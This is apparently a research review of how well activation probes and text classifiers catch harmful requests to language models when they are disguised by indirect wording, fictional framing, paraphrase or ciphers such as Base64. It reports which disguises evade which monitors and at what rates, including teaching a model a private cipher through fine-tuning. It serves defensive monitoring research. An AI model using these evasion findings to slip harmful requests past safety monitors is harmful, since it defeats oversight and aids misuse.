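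In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they kept their harmless content but lost the original sentence patterns. Accuracy mostly recovered, because the probes raised far fewer false alarms. These are the shares of harmless prompts that they wrongly flagged before and after paraphrasing:

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
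|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0% |

The paper is a little unclear about which label is correct for the cleaned prompts. It predicts that a probe with real understanding would show "significantly reduced performance" on them, which makes sense only if the correct label is still "harmful". But its discussion of the paraphrases treats "harmless" as correct. The table above also uses "harmless", because the numbers fit that reading much better. Under the other reading, the probes would have labeled most of the cleaned prompts harmless, then labeled nearly all of them harmful once the suspicious phrasing was removed.

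Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instruction phrasing, such as "How to make a ...", and on trigger words. They infer the first from the recovery after paraphrasing, and the second from XSTest, where the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming questions.

The paraphrase result is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probes seem to classify most prompts as harmless when they don't resemble the harmful training data. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on others, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench, although these requests were not disguised. The probes might therefore classify a paraphrased cleaned prompt as harmless because it is unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would have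 helped to settle this and would have directly tested a disguise.

The researchers also claim that shallow pattern learning is inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. They tried other layers and other classifiers, including a small neural network, and all of them failed on new data. But they trained every version on harmful requests from one source and ordinary instructions from another. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and sentence form, so a classifier can separate them without learning anything subtler. One that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the same datasets. Schwarz's matched-pair probes did recover the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests, which suggests that better training data helps.

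When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the three models in the table above correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the ordinary instructions. Answering that question gives a model an explicit task and more computation, so a linear probe might not find the same judgement in the activations of the prompt alone. But these results make it unlikely that the probes failed because the models couldn't recognise harmful requests at all.

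### Probes compared with classifiers that see only words

How much a probe reads beyond vocabulary depends on the test and the model, as the results of Tsatsos for individual models show. On XSTest he always held out a type of safe question together with the unsafe questions that share its vocabulary. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73 there and 0.64 on OR-Bench. The probes beat it clearly on XSTest, but their lead shrank on OR-Bench in three of the four models:

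| Base model | Probe AUROC, XSTest | Probe AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The last three columns use each probe's default threshold of zero. The lead on OR-Bench was only 0.03 for Llama, which could easily be noise, but it was still 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. So these probes seem to detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much varies a lot from model to model.

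A probe's score depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used in the test. If Tsatsos had compared the toxic prompts only with ordinary instructions, every probe would have had an AUROC of at least 0.94. A developer who tests a probe this way could easily conclude that it detects harm reliably, then find that it blocks about a third of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. Questions in biology and chemistry raise the same problem because legitimate and dangerous work share vocabulary.

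Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe still works when the model changes. He trained probes on base models, which have not yet had chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model, fine-tuned on answers written by the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the reason may be that most of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has little effect.

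The threshold was less stable. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. A developer who moves a probe to a new model can probably keep its weights but needs to recheck its false alarm rate. The study used no role-play or encoded requests, so it doesn't show whether the probes would still detect disguised requests on a new model.

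### Stories without the alarming words

If a probe relies on trigger words and instruction phrasing, it should miss a harmful request that contains neither. For example, a user might describe a character with a problem and ask the model to continue the scene. The harmful content would then appear mainly in the answer. Good results on role-play prompts that contain a blunt request are therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect this kind of fiction.

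Rahman (2026) tested something close to this in *Truth Lies Deep*. He trained linear probes on explicit harmful and safe prompts, then ran them on 100 harmful requests disguised as film scripts, educational role-play or debugging tasks. None of these requests contained the trigger words from the training set. Probes at the last layer detected 18% of them in Phi-3-mini and 22% in Gemma-2B. Probes about 15% of the way through the network detected 58% to 65% across those two models and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rahman concludes that the early layers represent the harm, but that this signal is lost in later layers as the fictional framing becomes dominant.

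The low detection rate at the last layer fits the prediction well. The claim about early layers is harder to accept because the test included no harmless stories. An early probe that catches 60% of harmful film scripts might also flag 60% of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found no early advantage on unfamiliar harmful requests, where probes at the first layer caught 23% to 33% and those at the last layer caught 34% to 43%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also reports the opposite trend in a random sample from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, where the average harm score of harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 while that of harmless prompts stayed near zero. That sample wasn't limited to stories, so scores could still collapse at later layers when requests are framed as fiction. But the evidence for this comes from 100 prompts and three small models, so moving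 a probe to an early layer because of it would be risky.

### The same intent in milder words

The best controlled evidence on wording comes from Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks. The indirect version implies the aim and the blunt one states it outright. Language models and human annotators checked that all three versions had the same intent.

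Google's Gemma-4-31B became far more willing to help as the wording softened. Karne sampled eight answers to each prompt, and the model complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. The monitors that read its activations moved in the other direction. Two were probes trained on 3,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a linear one and an attention probe, and the third was Karne's own version of Latent Guard. He set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless user messages and kept it fixed:

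| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect and refused by the model: flagged | Indirect and answered by the model: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 94% | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 72% | 44% | 66% | 24% |

The monitors still separated the indirect requests from the harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92. As before, the ranking is good but the threshold is too high, and lowering it only partly fixes the problem. When Karne set the threshold on the model's harmfulness direction to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, half of the indirect requests that the model answered still scored below it.

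Karne's linear probe caught 94% of blunt requests from benchmarks it hadn't trained on, including HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probe caught less than a third of the requests in HarmBench. The two tests differ in several ways, and some of Karne's blunt requests were rewritten to make the harm especially obvious. Karne's broader training set probably accounts for much of the difference, but it didn't make the probe robust to indirect wording.

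Karne tested whether indirect requests are simply milder requests, which the monitor would be right to pass. The test covered 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered in a milder form. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344, both judged at least one answer harmful. The results mostly rule out that explanation, but a harmful answer doesn't prove that an indirectly worded question came from someone with harmful intent.

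Text classifiers had the same weakness. The four that Karne tested flagged 15% to 59% of the indirect requests, and he used one of them, Qwen3Guard, to look for the cause. He computed how its activations change, on average, when an indirect request is reworded bluntly, then added that change to its activations while it processed indirect requests. Its flag rate on indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A change computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests worked nearly as well, so Qwen3Guard apparently treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

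When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on matched harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, the share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%. Fine-tuning on the harmful versions alone reached 98% but caused more false alarms on harmless text. Nobody seems to have trained a linear probe this way yet. Doing so would take little compute and would show whether the activations contain enough information to separate harmful requests from harmless ones when both are worded indirectly.

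Karne's rewrites aren't stories, so his results apply to fiction only by extension. But a story, like his rewrites, often implies the aim of a request instead of stating it. The drop in harmfulness also agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw under persuasive rewriting.

### Learning the goal and the framing separately

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to detect the framing of an attack instead of its goal. They suppose that a model weighs the benefits of complying against the harms, and that the framing changes the weights. Suppose a request has a benefit of 3 and a harm of 4. With equal weights the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model refuses. If a fictional framing halves the weight on harm, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the model complies, although the goal hasn't changed. The weighing is a metaphor, and the researchers don't measure any such weights,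 but it gives them a reason to look for information about framing in the activations.

They first built a dataset, GoalFrameBench, from existing jailbreaks and harmless requests. They had GPT-4.1 write new goals for the same framing and new framings for the same goal. For example, the harmful goal of getting a guide to cheating in online exams appears both as research for a film script and as a story set in a cyberpunk world. The dataset has 6,269 prompts, including the goals stated without any framing. These form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 pairs that share a framing.

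The next component, ReDAct, is a small neural network that takes an activation from a frozen language model and produces two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Its training loss has three main parts:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × overlap + reconstruction error

The contrastive loss pulls the goal vectors of two prompts together if they share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't, and it treats framing vectors the same way. Suppose a prompt's goal vector has a similarity of 0.8 to that of a prompt with the same goal and 0.6 to that of a prompt with a different goal. The researchers divide similarities by 0.1 and exponentiate them, so the matching prompt's share of the total is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or about 0.88. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, about 0.13, and it shrinks as the matching prompt gets closer. The overlap term is the average squared dot product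 of a prompt's goal and framing vectors, and it discourages overlap in the information they hold. The reconstruction term penalises ReDAct if the original activation can't be rebuilt from both vectors together.

The two vectors only partly separate goal from framing. In Llama-3-8B, the identity of the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector, but also 18% of the variation in the framing vector. The identity of the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, hardly more than the goal did. For Mistral-7B, the paper gives two different sets of figures, and in one of them the goal explains slightly more of the variation in the framing vector than the framing does.

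The detector, FrameShield, estimates the normal range of framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts in GoalFrameBench. It subtracts their average from a new prompt's vector and rescales the result so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction. It then discards the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variation among harmless prompts, and the score is the squared length of what remains. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless prompts. For example, if the rescaled vector is (1, 0.5, 3) and FrameShield discards the first two directions, the score is 3² = 9. The threshold would be about 3.8 if the rescaled values for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, so FrameShield would flag this prompt.

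One version of FrameShield reads the last layer. The other reads a layer from the second half of the network, which the researchers select using 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts. They compared both with JBShield, which looks for concepts of toxicity and jailbreaking in the activations, and on the original jailbreaks they also compared the last-layer version with the text classifier Llama Guard. These are the accuracies:

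| Model | GoalFrameBench: JBShield | GoalFrameBench: FrameShield, last layer | GoalFrameBench: FrameShield, selected layer | Original jailbreaks: Llama Guard | Original jailbreaks: JBShield | Original jailbreaks: FrameShield, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 60% | 77% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 53% | 84% | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 75% | 91% | 97% |
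| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 76% | 79% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | – | 83% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | – | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | – | 87% | 84% |

On GoalFrameBench, FrameShield with the selected layer beat JBShield for all eight models, though by only one point for Llama-3. With the last layer, it beat JBShield for seven.

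FrameShield and Llama Guard were probably tested on different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Farzam and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard's accuracy of 60% and F1 of 0.75 on Llama-3 are exactly what a detector would score if it caught 60% of the prompts in a test set containing only harmful ones. FrameShield's 96% and 0.86 are possible only if about 12% to 16% of its test prompts were harmful. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 84% to 88% accurate on such a set. FrameShield's scores also imply that it caught at least three-quarters of the harmful prompts, so it may well have done better than Llama Guard on this model, but the 36-point gap in accuracy is not a meaningful measure of how much better.

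### Would honest fiction set it off?

A detector of suspicious framing can wrongly flag requests from novelists and game writers, who have good reasons to set up characters, scenarios and scripts. This risk is built into the method, because if the framing vector contained only framing, a harmful and a harmless request in the same story would produce the same vector and the same score. FrameShield would then have to flag both or pass both.

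GoalFrameBench contains harmless fiction. In one example, a novelist wants a chapter in which two colleagues work out how to get home safely after drinking. In another, a film consultant asks how a character protects creative work from piracy. Some of these prompts reuse the framing of a harmful prompt but replace its goal with a harmless one. Harmless prompts from the same dataset also define FrameShield's normal range, so the detector doesn't treat every mention of a novel as abnormal.

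FrameShield must be using something besides the framing to separate harmful from harmless prompts that share one. It could be using information about the goal that remains in the framing vector, or differences in style that GPT-4.1 introduced when it rewrote the prompts. Farzam and colleagues deliberately accept some overlap between the two vectors because they expect removing all of it to hurt detection. A further test gives some support, though mixed, to the idea that the goal matters. On kinds of goals left out of FrameShield's normal range, accuracy with the selected layer fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B, but rose from 76% to 83% on Llama-3 and Mistral. The accuracy of a detector that ignored goals shouldn't change this much when only the goals are new.

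The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for harmless fiction, but its accuracy and F1 figures allow a rough estimate for harmless prompts in general. For the last-layer version of FrameShield on Llama-2, an accuracy of 58% means 42 errors per 100 prompts. An F1 of 0.70 then implies about 49 correct flags, which leaves only 9 harmless prompts correctly passed. If half of the test prompts were harmless, FrameShield wrongly flagged about 41 of 50, or 82%. The same calculation gives about 65% for Vicuna-7B and 4% for Llama-3. These estimates assume an even split, but they suggest that on some models the false-alarm rate was far above the 5% the threshold should produce.

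Other tests provide only a little evidence about fiction. XSTest includes safe questions about the privacy of fictional characters, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) cites one, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", as an example of a question that makes cautious detectors raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues and Tsatsos both used XSTest, but neither gives a false-alarm rate for these questions. The questions are also short and ask about a story, which makes them quite different from a page of instructions for writing one.

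The harmless fiction in GoalFrameBench isn't much like real writers' requests either. GPT-4.1 wrote it in the style of jailbreaks, often with a disclaimer that the text is purely fictional. Most of the printed examples have wholesome goals, while a crime writer is more likely to ask about poisons, burglary or fraud. In the hardest harmless example, a novelist asks for a detailed account of how cults recruit people, including step-by-step strategies and manipulation techniques. The dataset labels this harmless because the goal is to describe how real cults have indoctrinated people. Reasonable moderators could disagree about that prompt, so any false-alarm rate for dark fiction will depend partly on the labellers' judgement.

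## Experiments with ciphers, Base64 and other encodings

Encoding hides the alarming words that a story or persona often leaves in place, so a probe can detect the harm only if the language model decodes the text. The experiments support this fairly clearly. When a model couldn't read a cipher, probes ranked harmful requests only slightly better than guessing. After researchers taught the model the cipher, the same probes did almost as well as on plain text. But most of this evidence comes from models taught this way, and one of the main tests included no harmless requests in cipher, so it can't show whether the probe detected the harm or the cipher.

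### Decoding while reading and while writing

A model may decode a Base64 request while reading the prompt, or it may only recognise the string as Base64 and then write out the decoded sentence as the first step of its reasoning. A probe applied only to prompt activations can detect the content only in the first case.

A probe that also runs on the tokens the model generates may catch an encoded request that it missed in the prompt. Once the model decodes the request in its reasoning, the probe should score the decoded text much like a plain request. A text classifier may also catch the request at this stage if it has access to the reasoning or if the answer is in plain language. The probe has a clearer advantage when the answer is encoded too, because a small text classifier may then be unable to read either the prompt or the answer.

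### Which models can decode

Many small open models can't read the common encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Base64 and ROT13 on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B failed to decode ROT13, and Llama failed on Base64 too. The Qwen models could read at least some Base64, but their answers to Base64 requests were only slightly more harmful on average than their answers to plain English requests from the same benchmark. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the 14B model averaged 0.139 for Base64 and 0.088 for plain English, and the 32B model averaged 0.112 and 0.095. About a fifth of the Base64 answers scored above 0.3. The models may have refused the other requests or misread them, and the scores don't show which.

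*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured decoding on a wider range of 19 encodings, from lookalike letters to full ciphers. Llama-3.1-8B never decoded 12 of them, and Mistral-7B never decoded 14.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared how well models of several sizes answered science questions in plain text and in a substitution cipher. The gap was smaller for larger models, and models of around 8 billion parameters reasoned too poorly in cipher to be much use to an attacker.

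The strongest chatbots can probably read all the common encodings. In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 separated harmful from harmless encoded requests so well that it almost certainly read most of them. But it may have decoded them in its reasoning, so this doesn't show that a probe on the prompt would have found the content.

When a probe misses an encoded request that the model can't read, the miss is harmless because the model can't help with the request either. Misses matter on models that can decode the request, but few researchers have run probes on those models.

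### A probe that looks for sustained evidence

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of the decoding condition. They designed their probe to reduce the false alarms that biology and chemistry terms set off in legitimate conversations, and then tried it on ciphers.

The probe computes a linear score for each token from activations in all layers of the model, then averages the scores over a sliding window of the 16 most recent tokens. In training, the score for a whole exchange between user and chatbot is the mean of the eight highest window averages. He and colleagues intend this to stop a single dangerous word from deciding the result.

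The rule is less strict than it sounds because the windows overlap. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, the sixteen windows containing that token each average 2, so the top eight also average 2. A passage of 16 tokens that each score 2 gets a slightly lower score, 1.75, because only one window covers all of it. The top-eight rule therefore doesn't distinguish a single token with an extreme score from a suspicious passage, and the probe has to learn from its training data not to give harmless tokens extreme scores.

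A second change to the training pushes in that direction. The loss for each exchange is

loss = classification error + 0.01 × V

where V measures how much the window scores vary, and counts only for harmless exchanges. It is a weighted variance, with more weight on high-scoring windows. If a harmless exchange has two windows that score 0 and 2, V is about 0.96. If both score 1, V is 0, although the plain average is the same. The probe therefore pays a small price for spikes in harmless text. He and colleagues also tried the penalty on harmful exchanges, but performance mostly fell, probably because a harmful conversation can have several suspicious passages far apart.

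In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives the newest window a weight of 0.1. Its score can therefore change as the model generates its response, which gives the probe a second chance to detect an encoded request.

Both changes improved detection. He and colleagues used the same low-false-alarm version of AUROC as Cunningham and colleagues, on which random guessing scores about 0.02 instead of 0.5. For biology exchanges on Llama-3.1-8B, the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* scored 0.654. The top-eight rule raised that to 0.788, and the variance penalty to 0.822.

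Some of the harmless test prompts involved fiction. In two of the printed examples, a science-fiction writer asks for believable names for invented diseases. The older sliding-window probe flagged both, apparently because of the disease names, but the new probe did not. Most of the probes, including the new one, wrongly flagged players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that requiring sustained evidence helps when a dangerous word appears in passing and does little when the whole conversation is about a fictional outbreak.

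### Comparison with fine-tuned text classifiers

He and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to read each exchange and answer whether it was harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, this added about 90 million parameters, compared with 262,000 for the probe. These are the scores on the same low-false-alarm measure:

| Domain | Probe | Fine-tuned text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.822 | 0.824 |
| Chemistry | 0.763 | 0.664 |
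| General high-stakes conversations | 0.665 | 0.740 |

The biology and general results are for Llama. The chemistry pair may be for another model, because the paper doesn't specify which model it used for that pair and elsewhere gives the probe's average for Llama in chemistry as 0.817.

The probe's tie with the classifier in biology is impressive, because the probe is more than 300 times smaller than the classifier's added parameters. But the biology score averages two different tests. The probe scored 0.960 when harmful exchanges came from attack exercises and harmless ones from everyday chatbot use, but only 0.683 when both kinds were conversations about biology. The general data are less relevant because they are labelled by whether a conversation has serious consequences, for example for someone's health or legal status. Conversations with a worried patient and a would-be poisoner could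 both count as high-stakes, so the classifier's lead on these data is weak evidence that it detects harm better.

### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

For the cipher test, He and colleagues ran the biology probe on exchanges in five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read. They then fine-tuned the model on each cipher and ran the same probe again without retraining it. These are the ordinary AUROCs:

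| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced by number codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters rearranged within each word | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letters replaced by grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters replaced using a scrambled alphabet | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the AUROC was 0.999. Three other probes improved similarly, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned to read the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 after. So the improvement came from the model learning the cipher, and the method of combining scores made little difference.

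This is good evidence for the decoding condition, because the model's ability changed while the probe stayed the same. The low scores before fine-tuning also make it unlikely that the probe simply reacted to strange text, assuming the harmless exchanges were also in cipher, as the test's description implies.

This result is weaker evidence that a deployed probe would catch encoded requests. It is reported as ordinary AUROC, and in the same study the probe scored 0.982 on plain biology exchanges by AUROC but only 0.822 by the stricter measure. He and colleagues also don't give miss rates for ciphered text at a threshold set on plain text, and Tsatsos's tests of distilled models showed that fine-tuning a model can shift its probe scores.

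The near-perfect score on plain text suggests that the exchanges were easy to tell apart. If the test used the same mixture of attack exercises and everyday chats on which the probe did best, the probe would have had most of the information it needed even if the model had decoded only the topic. The figures also don't show when the model decoded the text, because they include only one AUROC for each cipher and none for separate parts of the exchange.

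### Monitoring a fine-tuning service

When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, a customer could realistically teach it a private cipher using data that looks harmless and can get past the company's filters. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark for defences against this, using Llama-3.1-70B. It includes copies of the model fine-tuned on ciphers and copies fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins.

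Their defence is a linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 32. They trained it on activations from several fine-tuned copies at once, so that it wouldn't depend on the quirks of one copy, and tested it on three ciphers it hadn't seen. One was a substitution cipher with a new key, and one hid its message inside innocent-looking text. Both had close relatives in the training data. The third replaced letters with grid coordinates, which the researchers count as a new family of ciphers. These are the shares of harmful items that each monitor caught:

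| Monitor | Substitution, new key | Hidden in ordinary text | Grid coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model, prompted to judge harm | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe was the most consistent, but the prompted models did slightly better on two of the three ciphers. They had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so they could score well on obviously encoded text without decoding it. They did worse when the cipher looked like normal writing. On another cipher of this kind, which was in the probe's training data, the Claude model caught only 45.8%. OpenAI's moderation service, a small text classifier, caught almost nothing, much like the small text classifiers that Waibl and colleagues tested.

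The probe could also have scored well by recognising only ciphers, or models trained on them, because all the cipher prompts in the test were harmful. The researchers included no harmless ones because they left harmless use of a cipher-trained model undefined. The probe was 99.6% to 100% accurate on the ordinary fine-tuned models, some of which handled protein data, which often contain long strings of letters that aren't words. So it probably wasn't flagging everything unusual, but protein sequences are a poor substitute for harmless messages in the same cipher.

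This ambiguity might not matter to a company. Few customers need a chatbot that talks in a private cipher, so blocking all such conversations could do little harm. The ambiguity matters more for a public chatbot, because programmers have legitimate reasons to paste Base64 into prompts.

Youstra and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless examples, removed it, and fitted a new one to what was left. They repeated this hundreds of times. The first hundred or so directions each separated the test examples almost perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th. The researchers conclude that harm is represented in many dimensions, so a single probe may miss some of it. That could be right, but if the harmful examples are in cipher and come from differently trained models, many of these directions could reflect those differences rather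 than harm.

### Does a probe need examples in cipher?

He et al. and Youstra et al. seem to disagree about whether probes work on ciphers missing from their training data. He et al.'s biology probe ranked encoded exchanges well despite having seen no examples in those ciphers. Youstra et al. found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, and that adding even one family of ciphers to its training data greatly improved it.

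The difference in results is probably due in part to the metrics. Youstra and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold, while He and colleagues report AUROC. A cipher that lowers all scores equally would reduce accuracy but leave AUROC unchanged. Training on one cipher could then help by moving the threshold, without making the probe any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It could also help by making the probe flag enciphered text.

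The biology probe also combined scores from many tokens and covered a single kind of harm, while the fine-tuning monitor read one token and covered many kinds. The models in the fine-tuning study had learned to give harmful answers in cipher, which may have changed their activations more than learning the cipher alone would have. Running both probes on harmful and harmless messages in the same ciphers, and reporting AUROC as well as miss rates, would resolve most of the uncertainty about which of these differences matter.

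### Ruling out length, memory and format

Zhang and colleagues show that a probe can easily appear to read encoded text. They examined the activations of two text classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, to find out whether each had failed to decode an encoded request or had decoded it and passed it anyway. They trained a linear probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain requests on matching topics, then applied it unchanged to the same requests in 19 encodings. The classifiers read the text without writing out a decoded version, so any decoding had to happen during reading.

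The usual way to check such a result is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and see whether the probe does better with the real ones. Zhang and colleagues then added three stricter checks. These are the numbers of encodings that passed as each check was added:

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Still does when only requests of similar length trade labels | 6 | 7 |
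| Clearly beats its score on encodings the base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Works on requests it wasn't trained on | 3 | 4 |

Most of the apparent decoding reflected a difference in average length between harmful and harmless requests. The encodings preserved that difference, so a probe could rank the requests by length alone. Length might also explain why He and colleagues' probes scored 0.57 to 0.67 on ciphers that the model couldn't decode.

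Probe results on encoded requests can be misleading. Llama Guard 3's base model couldn't decode a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Yet the probe seemed to show that Llama Guard 3 had decoded 77 of 100 harmful requests in that cipher and blocked none of them.

The probe also partly memorized its training requests. The encoding replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. When the plain versions of requests were in the training data, the probe's highest AUROC on the encoded versions was 0.985. On requests that weren't in the training data, that fell to 0.845, compared with 0.935 in plain text. So the encoding hid some of the harm from the probe, but by no means all of it.

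The encodings that passed every check leave most of the text intact. They include lookalike letters, invisible characters between the visible ones, and reversed word order, which Zhang and colleagues used only as a control. Llama Guard 3 let through 17 of 100 harmful requests written with invisible characters, and the probe detected harm in about 8 of those 17. WildGuard let through 29, and the probe detected harm in about 7. These figures are small and uncertain, and the one for Llama Guard 3 ranged from 2 to 16 depending on how the researchers split the data. Still, they suggest that probing a classifier's activations could catch some of the harmful requests that the classifier lets through.

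Neither classifier blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher, and the probe gave no reliable reading for these ciphers. Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured because a linear probe at one position can miss information stored in another form. For most ciphers, though, the simplest explanation for these results is that the classifiers couldn't decode them.

They also found little sign that these classifiers flag text merely because it is encoded, unlike PIGuard in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues. WildGuard was an apparent exception, blocking 25 of 100 harmful requests written with extra accent marks. But it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests in ordinary text, so the 25 blocks are not good evidence of partial success.

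Models may decode some encodings only as they write, though the evidence is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, on which Llama Guard 3 is built, could write out the plain text of at least some requests in seven of the 19 encodings, but the probe gave a reliable reading for only three of those seven. For WildGuard, the figure was four out of five. The gap could also arise because training a model as a classifier weakened its decoding, or because 100 requests of each kind were too few to detect a faint signal.

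### Base64, leetspeak and less common languages

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) offers a more direct result on common encodings. Its detector is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal representations. The cipher test covers twelve encodings, including Base64 and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Eight of the twelve are Caesar ciphers. These are the accuracies on harmful prompts for it and some of the text classifiers in the comparison:

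| Detector | Widely used languages | Less common languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| AegisGuard, permissive setting | 83.4% | 59.1% | 44.2% |
| AegisGuard, defensive setting | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

OMNIGUARD did far better on ciphers than Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, which fits the argument that a classifier built on a model's activations benefits from the model's ability to read encoded text. AegisGuard did even better in its defensive setting, but switching to that setting nearly doubled its score without improving its ability to read the ciphers, so it may have flagged many encoded prompts because they looked suspicious.

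These figures are probably detection rates on harmful prompts alone. On an even mixture, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 50% accurate, so scores of 16% make sense only if most of the prompts were harmful. If so, the figures don't show how often OMNIGUARD would flag a harmless message in Base64. The average is also hard to interpret because the full list of ciphers includes Caesar shifts that aren't in the test set. If the researchers trained the classifier on those, most of the test ciphers were very similar to ones used in training.

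Other languages are an easier case, because models learn to read them in ordinary training. He and colleagues trained their probe only on English exchanges and got an AUROC of 0.999 on English and 0.997 on other languages. Training on all languages made almost no difference. They don't give separate results for less common languages, which a model might understand less well.

### When a model decodes only part of a request

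A model might understand enough of an encoded request to give useful help but represent the harm too weakly for a probe to flag it. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured both the usefulness of a model's answers and a probe's scores on requests that the model only partly decoded.

Suppose a probe flags requests that score above 2, and a harmful request scores 4 in plain text and 0 when the model can't read it. If the score rises in proportion to the share of words the model decodes, decoding 40% of them gives a score of 1.6, and the probe doesn't flag the request. The model might still be able to help with it, depending on which words it decoded and how well it guessed the rest.

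Zhang and colleagues found a lower AUROC for lookalike letters, which shows that a disguise can weaken the signal without removing it. But their models only classify requests, so the results don't show whether a chatbot in the same state would have given useful help.

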